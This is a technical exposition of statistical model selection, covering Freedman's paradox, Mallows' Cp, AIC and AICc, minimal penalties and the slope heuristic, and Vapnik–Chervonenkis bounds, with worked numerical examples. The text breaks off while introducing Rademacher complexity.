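In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published a short demonstration of how badly searching can mislead. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent normal random numbers and treated the last column as the response. The other 50 were predictors with no connection to it. He regressed the response on all 50, dropped every predictor whose p-value was above 25%, and fitted the survivors again to the same 100 rows. Freedman did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1000 times, with these averages:

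| | All 50 predictors | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The regression on all 50 predictors already explains half of the variation in pure noise. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the exact distribution of R² in this case. With p coefficients including the intercept, its mean is (p − 1)/(n − 1), so R² is close to p/n when both are large. The F test is not misleading at this stage, because the F statistic divides the explained variation by the number of coefficients and is close to 1, as expected for noise.

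Screening invalidates the F test. The smaller regression has a lower R² because the models are nested, but its F statistic more than triples and the average p-value falls well below 5%. A rough calculation for orthogonal predictors shows why. About a quarter of them, 12 or 13, pass the screen. They have the largest squares and account for about 72% of the sum of squares that all 50 absorbed, or 36 units out of 100. The screened fit therefore uses about 36 degrees of freedom, but the F test counts only 12 or 13.

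The calculation implies an R² of 0.36 after screening. The rerun in *Linear Model and Extensions*, also with 1000 repetitions, gave values centred on about 0.37, compared with Alexej's 0.31. Fifty random predictors with only 100 observations each are substantially correlated by chance, so a simulation can differ noticeably from the 0.36 calculated for orthogonal predictors. The conclusion is the same at either simulated value.

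Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods produces "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) examined the coefficients in a smaller version of his experiment, with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes one variable at a time, with a threshold of 15%. For the variables it kept, only 42% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, zero.

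Lukacs and colleagues also tried a predictor with a weak effect, a true coefficient of 0.05. In the samples where stepwise selection kept it, its average estimate was 0.168, because selection kept it only when the sample exaggerated the effect. They blame picking one best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions from it alone, and they expect other selection methods to do about as badly. Averaging the estimates over all the models lowered the average estimate to 0.031 and brought the coverage for noise predictors back to about 95%.

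Milder screening also affects p-values. Some analysts test individual coefficients only after the overall F test has rejected the hypothesis that all of them are zero, and *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) corrects the later p-values for that first step.

### Constraint and degrees of freedom

The least-squares results suggest a general rule that a more constrained fit has higher training error but fewer degrees of freedom, and so less optimism. Kaufman and Rosset prove this rule in two settings. The first is symmetric linear smoothing, which includes penalised ridge regression. Each fitted value there is a weighted sum of the responses, with fixed, symmetric weights. The second is least-squares regression with normal noise, where restricting the coefficients to a convex set never increases the degrees of freedom. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between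 any two of its points.

Outside these settings the rule can fail, as a simple counterexample with two observations shows. The first response is uniform between −1 and 1, and the second is always 2. The small model is the segment of fitted values from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The large model is the disk of radius 1 around the origin, which contains the segment. Least squares picks the point of the model nearest to the data. On the segment that point is directly below the data, so the first fitted value equals the first response and their covariance is 1/3. On the disk the nearest point lies on the edge, in the direction of the data, and it moves sideways less than half as far as the data do, so the covariance is only about 0.16. The smaller model therefore has the larger covariance, and it also fits worse, with an expected residual sum of squares of 4 against about 1.2.

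The failure is more extreme when the smaller set is not convex. Kaufman and Rosset take two responses with means 1 and 0 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The large model contains every pair of fitted values (0, b) and has one degree of freedom. The small model contains only (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the fit switches between them whenever the second response changes sign. The covariance between the second response and its fitted value is about 0.08. Dividing by the variance, 0.01, gives about 8 degrees of freedom for a choice between two points. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would double that number. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, show more generally that the degrees of freedom for least squares over a non-convex set can be unbounded, and that they can exceed the number of observations even in very simple settings.

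The lasso is a more practical counterexample. It penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. That number usually grows as the penalty weakens, but it can also shrink. When predictors are correlated, the lasso may select one predictor in place of two others under a strong penalty, then may drop it once the penalty is weak enough for both of the others to enter the model.

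Kaufman and Rosset ran 5000 simulations of a regression with three predictors and 1001 observations. The fit with λ = 0.5 had both a higher training error and more degrees of freedom than the fit with λ = 0.1. It is the worse choice there because both parts of its expected error are higher.

In the penalised form of ridge regression, the terms d²/(d² + λ) all shrink as λ grows, so the optimism falls. In the form that limits the sum of squared coefficients, Kaufman and Rosset found a case where raising the limit first increased the optimism and then reduced it. Their example, which they call contrived, relies on unequal noise variances, 0.1 for one response and 3 for the other. The two forms can differ because the penalty that matches a given limit varies from sample to sample, and the optimism is an average over samples.

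These cases don't affect nested least squares with regressors fixed in advance, where each non-redundant regressor adds exactly one degree of freedom. But they mean that under other kinds of constraint, the size of the set is an unreliable guide to the optimism.

### Candidates that are not nested

Training error always favours the larger of two nested models, but this is not guaranteed when neither model contains the other. In *Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Non-nested Model Selection*, Tsao (2026) argues that no correction is needed in the non-nested case. By this argument, an engineer choosing among the exponential, log-normal and Weibull distributions for the lifetimes of a product would choose the one with the highest maximised likelihood, regardless of the number of parameters. Tsao proves that this rule is consistent under some regularity conditions if the true model is among a fixed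 set of non-nested candidates.

His simulations compare the rule with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, so one for the exponential distribution and two for the log-normal. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples in which each method picked the wrong family.

| True family | Sample size | Highest likelihood wrong | AIC wrong |
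|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 51.3% | 21.9% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 13.5% | 48.8% |
| Exponential | 100 | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Log-normal | 100 | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the two families are equally likely to be true, the average error rates at n = 10 are 32% for choosing the highest likelihood and 35% for AIC. At n = 100 both are a little over 2%. Tsao therefore has a fair case that the penalty does little to help identify the true family, since it mostly reduces errors when one family is true and increases them when the other is. His example with real data, the annual rainfall of 70 cities, adds little to this case because four of the five candidates have two parameters each, and a penalty per parameter cannot change the order of those four.

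Overfitting is also a danger when the candidates are not nested. Efron's formula for optimism, the amount by which training error understates error on new data, involves only one model at a time. Fitting makes each candidate's training error too low, so comparing training errors is fair only if the candidates have about the same optimism.

One of Tsao's candidate models, the uniform distribution between −a and a, has a finite training error but an infinite expected loss on new data. Maximum likelihood sets a equal to the largest absolute value in the sample. With ten observations, a new one falls outside the fitted range with probability 1/11, whatever continuous distribution the data come from. The fitted density there is zero, so the log loss is infinite, which makes the expected loss infinite too. When the data were normal and n was 10, this model had the highest likelihood in 58% of Tsao's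 samples.

For a regression case, take the running example and suppose its columns have an average square of 1. Candidate A fixes the second coefficient at its true value, 0.5, and estimates the first, third and fourth. Candidate B sets the second coefficient to zero and estimates the first along with 40 useless ones. The two candidates have no functions in common, and A contains the true function. With normal noise of known variance, the candidate with the lower residual sum of squares has the higher maximized likelihood.

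| Candidate | Coefficients estimated | Expected training sum | Expected new-data sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 97 | 103 |
| B | 41 | 94.5 | 176.5 |

B has the lower training sum on average, although its predictions are far worse. Tsao's theorem is still correct, because it concerns large samples. As the number of observations grows and the coefficients stay the same, the signal that B leaves out grows in proportion, while the noise it absorbs stays at 41 units. A has the lower expected training sum only beyond about 107 observations, so an analyst with 100 would need to allow for the 41 coefficients.

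## Penalties proportional to the number of parameters

The optimism of least squares with D coefficients is 2σ²D/n, which does not depend on the unknown signal. A statistician who knows the noise variance σ² can therefore add the optimism to each model's training error and compare the totals. Colin Mallows published this rule in 1973 under the name Cp. Birgé and Massart (2007), in *Minimal penalties for Gaussian model selection*, date it to the early 1960s, when it was used to choose regression variables.

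### Mallows' Cp

Write RSS(D) for the residual sum of squares of the model with D coefficients. Multiplying the training error plus the optimism by n gives

Cp = RSS(D) + 2σ²D

The expected value of this sum is the expected squared error on n new responses. Mallows' version divides the sum by σ² and subtracts n, which doesn't change the ranking of the models.

In the running example, that error is lowest at D = 4, so the expected Cp selects model 4. On the four points from the polynomial example, Cp selects the straight line for any noise variance between 0.175 and 2.025, although the cubic has the lowest training error.

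A single sample can give a different answer. Cp selects model 4 over model 3 only when the squared component of the responses along the fourth regressor exceeds 2. With normal noise, this happens in about 43% of samples, although including the regressor would bring the fitted values closer to the signal in about 78% of all samples. Cp also keeps a given useless regressor in about 16% of samples.

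In practice σ² is usually unknown, and analysts estimate it from the residuals of one large model as RSS(D)/(n − D). If that model is too small, its residuals still contain signal and the estimate is too high. In the running example, model 50 gives 50/50 = 1 on average, which is correct, but model 1 gives 134.5/99, or about 1.36. Using model 1 raises the penalty per coefficient from 2 to 2.72, and Cp then drops the fourth regressor because including it lowers the expected RSS by only 2.5.

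Hirotugu Akaike's final prediction error avoids the choice by estimating the variance from each candidate's own residuals. Substituting RSS(D)/(n − D) for σ² in Cp gives

RSS(D) × (n + D)/(n − D)

This criterion works well for small models but becomes erratic as D approaches n. Model 99 of the running example leaves a single squared noise value, which the formula multiplies by 199. The result is below 104, the expected score of model 4, in about 53% of samples. Arlot cites a theorem that guarantees good results for this criterion only if no candidate has more than about 39% as many coefficients as there are observations.

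### Akaike's criterion step by step

Akaike extended the same reasoning to maximum likelihood in 1973. He wanted the fitted density closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is a constant minus the fitted density's expected log-likelihood on new data, so he needed to estimate this expected log-likelihood for each model.

Let θ be the k free parameters of a model. Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood of the n observations, and let Q(θ) be the expected log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ maximises L, and θ* maximises Q. If the model contains the true density, θ* is the true parameter value. The analyst can compute L(θ̂) but wants to know Q(θ̂).

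1. At the fixed value θ*, the expected value of L(θ*) is Q(θ*), because nobody used the data to choose θ*.
2. In a large sample, both L and Q are close to parabolas around their peaks, with the same curvature. For a single parameter the curvature is nI, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about θ. Moving a distance d from the peak lowers the curve by nId²/2.
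3. L peaks at θ̂, so L(θ̂) is higher than L(θ*) by about nI(θ̂ − θ*)²/2.
4. Q peaks at θ*, so Q(θ̂) is lower than Q(θ*) by the same amount.
5. The estimate θ̂ is approximately normal around θ* with variance 1/(nI), so nI(θ̂ − θ*)² has a mean of about 1. With k parameters, the corresponding quantity has approximately a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and its mean is k.

Together these steps give

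expected L(θ̂) ≈ Q(θ*) + k/2

expected Q(θ̂) ≈ Q(θ*) − k/2

The maximised log-likelihood is therefore too high by about k/2 on the training data, and the fitted density loses another k/2 on new data. Subtracting k corrects for both. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) multiplies the result by −2, so that lower values are better:

AIC = −2L(θ̂) + 2k

Haughton, in *A Review of some Aspects of Information Criteria for Model Selection*, leaves out the factor −2 and maximises L(θ̂) − k, which selects the same model.

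For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten throws, the fair-coin model has no free parameters and an AIC of 13.86. Letting the probability of heads vary lowers −2L(θ̂) to 12.22, but the penalty of 2 for the extra parameter brings the AIC to 14.22, so AIC selects the fair-coin model.

When a regression has normal noise with known variance σ², −2L(θ̂) is RSS(D)/σ² plus a constant. AIC is then Cp divided by σ², apart from that constant, so the two criteria choose the same model. Cp requires only least squares with uncorrelated errors of equal, known variance; the noise need not be normal, nor the sample large. The AIC argument covers any smooth likelihood with a unique best parameter value that is not on the edge of the allowed range, but it requires many observations per parameter and a model that contains the truth or comes close to it. Both criteria assume that the analyst fixed the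 list of models before seeing the data.

### When the model is wrong

The fifth step uses the variance 1/(nI), which is correct only if the model contains the true density. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1 to observations that have variance 4. The estimate is the sample mean, and nI(θ̂ − θ*)² is n times its squared distance from the true mean. This quantity has expected value 4, so the correct penalty on the log-likelihood is 4 for this one parameter, whereas AIC subtracts only 1.

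In 1976 Kei Takeuchi worked out the general correction, which replaces k with the sum of the diagonal entries of KJ⁻¹. J is the average curvature of the log-density and K is the covariance matrix of its gradient, both k × k matrices evaluated at θ*. If the model is true, J and K are equal and the sum is k. In the example, J is 1 and K is 4.

A practical drawback of Takeuchi's criterion is that the analyst must estimate both matrices from the same data. For a model with 20 parameters, the two matrices together have 420 distinct entries. The estimated penalty can be so noisy that AIC's fixed penalty does better, especially if the model is only slightly wrong.

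### When the sample is small

AIC can also fail badly when k is not small compared with n. In a regression with normal noise and unknown variance, the variance is a parameter too, so k = D + 1. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is RSS(D)/n, and apart from a constant

AIC = n ln(RSS(D)/n) + 2(D + 1)

As D approaches n, the RSS approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, while the penalty grows only in a straight line.

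An exact calculation replaces the large-sample approximation if the model contains the signal. Write s² for the fitted variance RSS(D)/n. On the training data, minus twice the log-likelihood is n ln s² + n plus a constant. On new responses the last n becomes the sum of squared errors divided by s². That sum has a mean of σ²(n + D) and is independent of s², while 1/s² has a mean of n/(σ²(n − D − 2)). The expected gap is therefore

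n(n + D)/(n − D − 2) − n = 2kn/(n − k − 1)

The corrected criterion, AICc, uses the penalty 2kn/(n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai developed it for regression and time series in 1989, and Birgé and Massart consider it a definite improvement on AIC in small samples. The penalty is close to AIC's 2k when n is much larger than k. For k = 5, it is 10.6 with 100 observations, 14.3 with 20 and 25 with 10.

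The next table puts the expected RSS of the running example into both formulas, as if the variance were unknown.

| D | Expected RSS | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 96 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 95 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 32.7 | 143.2 |
| 90 | 10 | −48.3 | 2044.7 |

Among models of moderate size, AIC and AICc both select D = 4. But beyond about 80 regressors, AIC falls below its value at D = 4, so minimizing it over the whole family would select a model that nearly reproduces the data. AICc does not have this problem. An analyst who uses plain AIC with an estimated variance has to exclude very large models beforehand.

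### How small a penalty can be

Cp and AIC correct the average training error of each model separately. Massart and Rivoirard (2025), in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*, point out that this is not enough to justify a selection rule, because nothing in the derivation keeps all the models close to their averages at the same time. They therefore consider a whole range of penalties and ask which of them work. The rule minimises

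RSS(D) + κσ²D

where κ = 2 gives Cp and κ = 0 gives selection by training error. The models form a nested family with one model for each dimension from 1 to N. The noise values are random signs, +σ or −σ with equal probability, which keeps the proofs short. The results extend to any bounded noise, and Birgé and Massart had already proved similar ones for normal noise.

Massart and Rivoirard prove that κ = 1 is the critical value:

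- If κ is below 1, the selected model has at least N/2 coefficients with probability as close to one as desired, once N is large enough. How large N must be depends on κ and the desired probability, but not on the signal or the noise level. This happens even when the signal is zero. The expected squared distance between the fitted values and the signal, summed over the observations, is then at least σ²N/4.
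- If κ is above 1, the expected squared distance is at most a constant times that of the best model in the family. The constant depends only on κ.

When the data are pure noise, each added regressor lowers the RSS by σ² on average and adds κσ² to the penalty. The criterion therefore changes on average by (κ − 1)σ² per regressor, so it keeps falling if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The same is true when there is a signal, once the models are large enough to contain it.

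The running example has the same drift from the fifth regressor onwards. The table gives the expected value of the criterion for three values of κ.

| D | Expected RSS | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1.1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199.5 | 199.5 | 199.5 | 199.5 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 101.2 | 101.8 | 104.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 99.6 | 100.4 | 104 |
| 5 | 95 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 105 |
| 10 | 90 | 99 | 101 | 110 |
| 50 | 50 | 95 | 105 | 150 |
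| 100 | 0 | 90 | 110 | 200 |

With κ = 0.9 the lowest value is at D = 100, and with κ = 1.1 it is at D = 4. At κ = 1, every model from D = 4 to D = 100 has the same expected value of 100.

The change is less sudden in a single sample. At κ = 1.1, model 5 is only 0.1 behind model 4 on average, so a little noise can put a larger model ahead. Massart and Rivoirard simulated 100 observations of a smooth curve that belongs to the three-dimensional model. The selected dimension dropped sharply near κ = 1, but the rule selected the true model only when κ was at least 1.3.

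A constant κ just above 1 is thus enough to avoid severe overfitting but is not a good choice. In Arlot's bound for normal noise, the oracle's risk is multiplied by 10/(κ − 1)⁴ for κ between 1 and 2, and by κ³ from 2 upwards. This factor is 100,000 at κ = 1.1 and 8 at κ = 2. A sharper bound applies when κ is within η of 2, for η up to 1/2. It multiplies the oracle's risk by 1 + 3η and adds a remainder that shrinks roughly as 1/n. In a large sample, a penalty close to Cp's therefore does nearly as well as the oracle.

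For a nested family with one model per dimension, and with the failure probability set to about 4/n, Arlot's theorem starts to apply at roughly 150,000 observations. The jump appears in simulations at n = 100, so the constants in the proof are very pessimistic. The evidence that the method works at ordinary sample sizes comes from simulations.

### One model per dimension, or very many

The critical value of 1 depends on how many models there are of each size. A selection rule compares all the models, so a single model whose RSS is unusually low can win. Massart and Rivoirard control this by giving each model m an allowance xₘ for bad luck. The penalty must then exceed

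σ²(√D + 2√(2xₘ))²

and the sum of e^(−xₘ) over all the models must be finite.

With one model per dimension, an allowance of αD is enough for any positive α. The sum is then at most 1/(e^α − 1), and the required penalty is σ²D(1 + 2√(2α))². With α = 0.0001 this penalty is only 1.06σ²D, but the sum can be as large as 10,000. Because the sum appears in the bound on the risk, the guarantee weakens as κ approaches 1.

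Birgé and Massart give a general formula. Let H(D) be the natural logarithm of the number of models with D coefficients, divided by D. The minimal penalty is

σ²D × (1 + 2√H(D) + 2H(D))

With one model per dimension, H is zero and the formula reduces to σ²D. If the number of models grows only as a power of D, H tends to zero and the minimal penalty approaches σ²D, though sometimes slowly. With D² models of dimension D, the minimal penalty is still about 1.8σ²D at D = 100.

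Cp's multiplier of 2 is far too small, however, when the analyst considers every subset of a large pool of regressors. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 regressors from 1000, which gives H = 4.8 and a multiplier of about 15. A sharper formula that Arlot reports for orthogonal regressors, 1 + 2 ln(p/D) for p candidates, gives 8.8.

If the 1000 regressors are orthogonal and all useless, minimising Cp, which is equivalent to minimising RSS + 2σ²D, over all subsets keeps every regressor whose squared noise component exceeds 2σ², or about 157 of them. The largest of 1000 such squares has a median of about 11.5σ², so the penalty per coefficient must be about that large to keep out nearly all of them. As the penalty per coefficient, κσ², grows, the number kept declines smoothly from 317 at κ = 1 to 157 at κ = 2, with no sudden drop at κ = 1.

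Looking for abrupt changes in the level of a series raises the same difficulty. Each possible position of a change acts as a candidate variable, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which positions matter. Arlot reports that good penalties for this problem combine D and D ln(n/D), with constants that researchers have had to calibrate by simulation.

### The slope heuristic

The critical constant has a practical use because an analyst can see it in the data without knowing σ². Birgé and Massart noticed two facts about least squares with few models per dimension. The minimal penalty, σ²D, is half the optimal one, 2σ²D. And the selected dimension drops abruptly when the penalty passes the minimal level. The slope heuristic combines the two facts:

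1. Fit every model and record its RSS.
2. For every constant C ≥ 0, find the model that minimises RSS(D) + C × D. The answer changes at only a finite number of values of C, so a program can compute all of them exactly.
3. Find the value of C at which the selected dimension drops most sharply. This is the estimate of σ².
4. Double it, and select the model that minimises RSS(D) + 2C × D.

The factor of 2 is there because the optimism has two equal parts, the fall in training error and the estimation error. The minimal penalty offsets only the fall in training error, and doubling it covers both.

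With the expected RSS of the running example, the second step gives this result:

| Constant C | Selected D |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 100 |
| 1 to 2.5 | 4 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 3 |
| 10 to 26 | 2 |
| 26 to 65 | 1 |
| above 65 | 0 |

The dimension drops by 96 at C = 1 and by 1 at every later change, so the estimate of σ² is 1. Doubling this gives a constant of 2, which selects D = 4.

The slope heuristic takes its name from another way of finding the constant. Once the models contain the signal, the RSS falls in a nearly straight line as D grows, with a slope of −σ². The analyst fits a line to the RSS of the large models, reverses the sign of its slope and doubles it to get the constant. In the simulation by Massart and Rivoirard, the slope gave a variance estimate of 0.988, where the true variance was 1.

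The two versions are closely related. A string stretched underneath the plotted points of RSS against D touches exactly the models that the second step can select, and its slopes are the values of C at which the selection changes. The largest drop in dimension corresponds to the string's longest straight segment.

The jump version assumes only that two models approximate the signal well, one of moderate size and one very large. The fitted-line version assumes that all the large models do, and Arlot has no proof that it works.

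### Choosing an elbow by eye

Many analysts use a simpler method with the same plot. They choose the model at the "elbow", where the training error stops falling steeply and levels off. This is a common way to choose the number of clusters, or the number of components in a principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few combinations of them.

In the running example, the first four regressors lower the expected RSS by 65, 26, 10 and 2.5, and each later one lowers it by 1. The plot bends most sharply at D = 1, but it also bends at 2 and 3. The choice of D depends on the observer and on the scale of the axes, since stretching one axis changes where the bend looks sharpest.

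Defining the elbow by a formula makes the method reproducible without solving the problem. Several geometric elbow detectors turn out to be penalties in disguise, according to Martino, Morgado and San Millán Castillo (2026), in *An index of effective number of variables for uncertainty and reliability analysis*. Let V(k) be the training error of model k minus that of the largest model considered, K. The detectors minimise

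V(k) + (V(0)/K) × k

The penalty per parameter is thus the total fall in training error divided by the number of models. It depends on where the analyst stopped adding models, as the running example shows.

| Largest model K | Penalty per coefficient | Selected D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.95 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.995 | 4 |

The good result at K = 100 is a coincidence. The penalty there is the total variation per observation, from signal and noise together, which in this example is almost exactly twice the noise variance.

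Martino and colleagues criticise this dependence on K and propose an index meant to remove it, an "effective number of variables" equal to

1 + 2 × [V(1) + … + V(K − 1)]/V(0)

For the expected RSS of the running example, the index is 2.7 when K = 10 and 51 when K = 100. It still depends heavily on K here because it counts the long linear decline in RSS from fitting noise as a small contribution from each regressor.

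The slope heuristic uses that straight decline to measure the noise and does not need a sharp corner in the curve. Arlot also cites proofs that choosing the point of greatest curvature is not consistent in several realistic problems, even as the noise vanishes or the sample grows. He reports one explanation, that the corner marks the minimal penalty, where overfitting just stops, so a model chosen there is still somewhat too large. The scree test, an elbow method for principal components, tends to keep one component too many, which fits this explanation.

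### Where the slope heuristic fails

The dimension sometimes falls in several smaller drops instead of one large one. In one of Arlot's simulated samples where this happened, three reasonable ways of locating the drop led to models with 14, 11 and 7 coefficients. He compared five versions of the heuristic on 10,000 samples with n = 100. When the correct order of the variables was known, all five selected the same model in 52% of samples, and at least three agreed in 97%. He then made the problem harder by alternating between the correct order and its reverse, so that half the models were very bad. All five then agreed in only 13% of samples, and at least three in 89%. The fitted-line version estimated σ² poorly in this setting because the bad models distorted the line.

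Arlot recommends that analysts never rely on one version without looking at the plot. They can take the model that at least three of the five versions select or, if there is none, switch to another method such as cross-validation. His simulations suggest that a penalty slightly above Cp's is best in small samples. In the easier setting, the best penalty was 1.12 times Cp's, but it lowered the risk by only about 1.5%.

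The factor of 2 can also be wrong, as in ridge regression, where the minimal and optimal penalties have different shapes. Let a be the factor by which ridge shrinks the fit along a regressor. Each regressor then contributes 2aσ² to the optimal penalty and (2a − a²)σ² to the minimal one. Without shrinkage, a is 1 and the ratio is 2. With ten regressors and a = 1/2 for each, the optimal penalty is 10σ² and the minimal one is 7.5σ², a ratio of 4/3. The original heuristic produces no clear jump on such fits. Arlot describes a modified version, developed with Francis Bach, that uses the minimal shape to find the jump and then applies the optimal one. Theorems similar to those for least squares support it.

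For the lasso, the shape of the minimal penalty depends on the unknown signal. Simplified shapes often work, but they sometimes fail in simulations, and cross-validation is the only remedy Arlot reports. When there are very many models per dimension, the ratio between the optimal and minimal penalties is also unknown, though he conjectures that it is above 1 and at most 2.

Arlot wrote in 2019 that the heuristic also had no theoretical support for classification under 0-1 loss, and that a proof would be hard to obtain because this loss jumps between two values and lacks the smoothness that existing proofs use. An analyst would also need to know the shape of the optimism for classifiers, up to a constant, which counting parameters does not reveal.

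## Penalties that hold for any source of data

Cp and AIC correct for a model's average optimism, and each depends on assumptions about the noise or the likelihood. In a 1974 book, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a more cautious method, structural risk minimisation. They bounded the gap between risk and training error for all the predictors in a model at once, whatever distribution the observations come from. Their method chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and bound, which Vapnik calls the guaranteed risk. The observations must still be independent, and new cases must come from the same distribution.

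The theory is simplest for classification under 0-1 loss.

### Finite models

Fix one classifier f before seeing the data. Its mistakes on the n observations behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of heads can stray from that probability:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.043 when n = 1000 and δ = 0.05.

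The inequality does not cover the fitted classifier f̂, because the analyst used the data to choose it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the gap between training error and risk is large. The task is to predict from a student's number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are 2n students, and the model contains every possible table of answers. A sample of n students leaves at least half of them unseen. The table that best fits the sample has no training error, but its answers for the unseen students are only guesses, so its risk is at least 1/4.

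The remedy is to make the bound hold for every classifier in the model, including whichever one the fit selects. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If the model has N classifiers, each can fail with probability δ/N, and the total stays within δ. The gap is then at most

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

for all N classifiers together, with probability at least 1 − δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same formula. Since N appears inside a logarithm, going from one classifier to 1024 raises the bound only from 0.043 to 0.073.

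### Sharing the failure probability among models

Choosing among models requires all their bounds to hold at once, so the models must share δ as well. One way is to let the bound for model k fail with probability at most δ/2^k. These shares add up to at most δ, even for an infinite list of models.

Suppose that model k divides the range of x into k cells and predicts one label in each cell. It contains 2^k classifiers. To get model k + 1, split one cell in two, in an order fixed beforehand. The models are nested, because the two halves can have the same label. Putting N = 2^k and failure probability δ/2^k into the formula gives the penalty

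√(((2k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The next table uses n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and made-up training errors. The last column gives the penalty under a different split of δ, in which the share for model k is δ/(k(k + 1)).

| Cells k | Training error | Penalty, share δ/2^k | Guaranteed risk | Penalty, share δ/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.094 | 0.254 | 0.088 |
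| 20 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.191 | 0.291 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.267 | 0.347 | 0.203 |

Among these five models, the rule selects k = 10, although the training error at k = 100 is half as large. With probability at least 95%, the risk of the selected classifier is below 0.254.

The analyst can choose the shares but has to fix them before anyone sees the data, since Hoeffding's inequality needs a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. Compared with shares that shrink quickly, slowly shrinking ones such as δ/(k(k + 1)) barely raise the penalties on small models and lower those on large ones. The choice hardly matters for some families, such as decision trees that ask the same d yes-or-no questions and label each of the 2^d resulting groups. There are 2^(2^d) such trees, and as d grows this count soon adds far more to the penalty than any reasonable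 share does.

A poor choice of shares weakens the guarantee without invalidating it. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) points out that the bound is of little use when a good predictor has a very small share. The order of the models also affects the strength of the guarantee. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, compares treating all quadratic boundaries between two classes as one model with placing the straight lines in a smaller model of their own. The second arrangement gives a stronger guarantee if the best boundary is a line and a weaker one if it is not. The theory does not determine which arrangement suits a problem. Sterkenburg defends the rule by arguing that any guarantee requires a preference for small models, and that this preference does not depend on the truth being simple.

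### Infinite models and the VC dimension

A model with infinitely many classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries in the plane, makes the union bound useless as it stands. But a finite sample can't tell most of these classifiers apart. Let G(m) be the largest number of different ways in which the model can label m points. Under the model of Kearns and colleagues, in which a function on an interval switches labels at most d times, the count is

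G(m) = 2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one switch allowed, 1000 points have only 2000 labellings, out of 2^1000 conceivable ones.

A model shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set it can shatter:

h = the largest m for which G(m) = 2^m

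One switch gives 4 labellings of two points, which is all of them, but only 6 of the 8 labellings of three, so h = 2. In general the switching model has h = d + 1, as do linear boundaries in d dimensions, and the k-cell model has h = k. The number of parameters does not determine h in general, since the rule that labels x by the sign of sin(αx) has a single parameter α and an infinite VC dimension.

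If h is finite, G(m) is at most (em/h)^h once m reaches h, so the number of labellings eventually grows only as a power of m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this in an argument with three steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of size n. If some classifier's risk exceeds its training error by ε, then its error on the second sample will probably exceed its training error by at least ε/2.
2. On the 2n pooled observations, the model can produce at most G(2n) different labellings.
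3. For any one labelling, a random division of the pool into two halves produces a difference of ε/2 with probability at most e^(−nε²/8).

The union bound over the labellings gives a failure probability of at most 2G(2n)e^(−nε²/8). Vapnik states a version with smaller constants, in which the penalty for a model of VC dimension h is

√((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n)

For h = 10, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 0.257. The ten-cell model also has h = 10, and counting its 1024 classifiers directly gave a penalty of 0.073.

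Under 0-1 loss, a finite VC dimension h is also necessary for a sample-size guarantee that covers every classifier in the model and every source of data. Sterkenburg calls this the fundamental theorem of the subject.

The gap is widest when the risk is near 1/2, because the number of mistakes then varies most from sample to sample. Vapnik therefore also gives a bound that depends on the training error. When the training error is zero, the penalty becomes four times the square of the ordinary one. For h = 10, the two penalties are nearly equal at n = 1000, but at n = 100,000 the penalty falls from 0.033 to 0.0045.

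### Penalties measured on the sample

The VC dimension measures a model's flexibility on the worst arrangement of points. Sancetta, an economist, points out that a penalty based on it ignores the sample and so overestimates the estimation error. Later penalties measure the model's flexibility on the actual sample.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can match random noise. Attach to each observation an independent random sign σᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Find the predictor in the model whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all possible signs:

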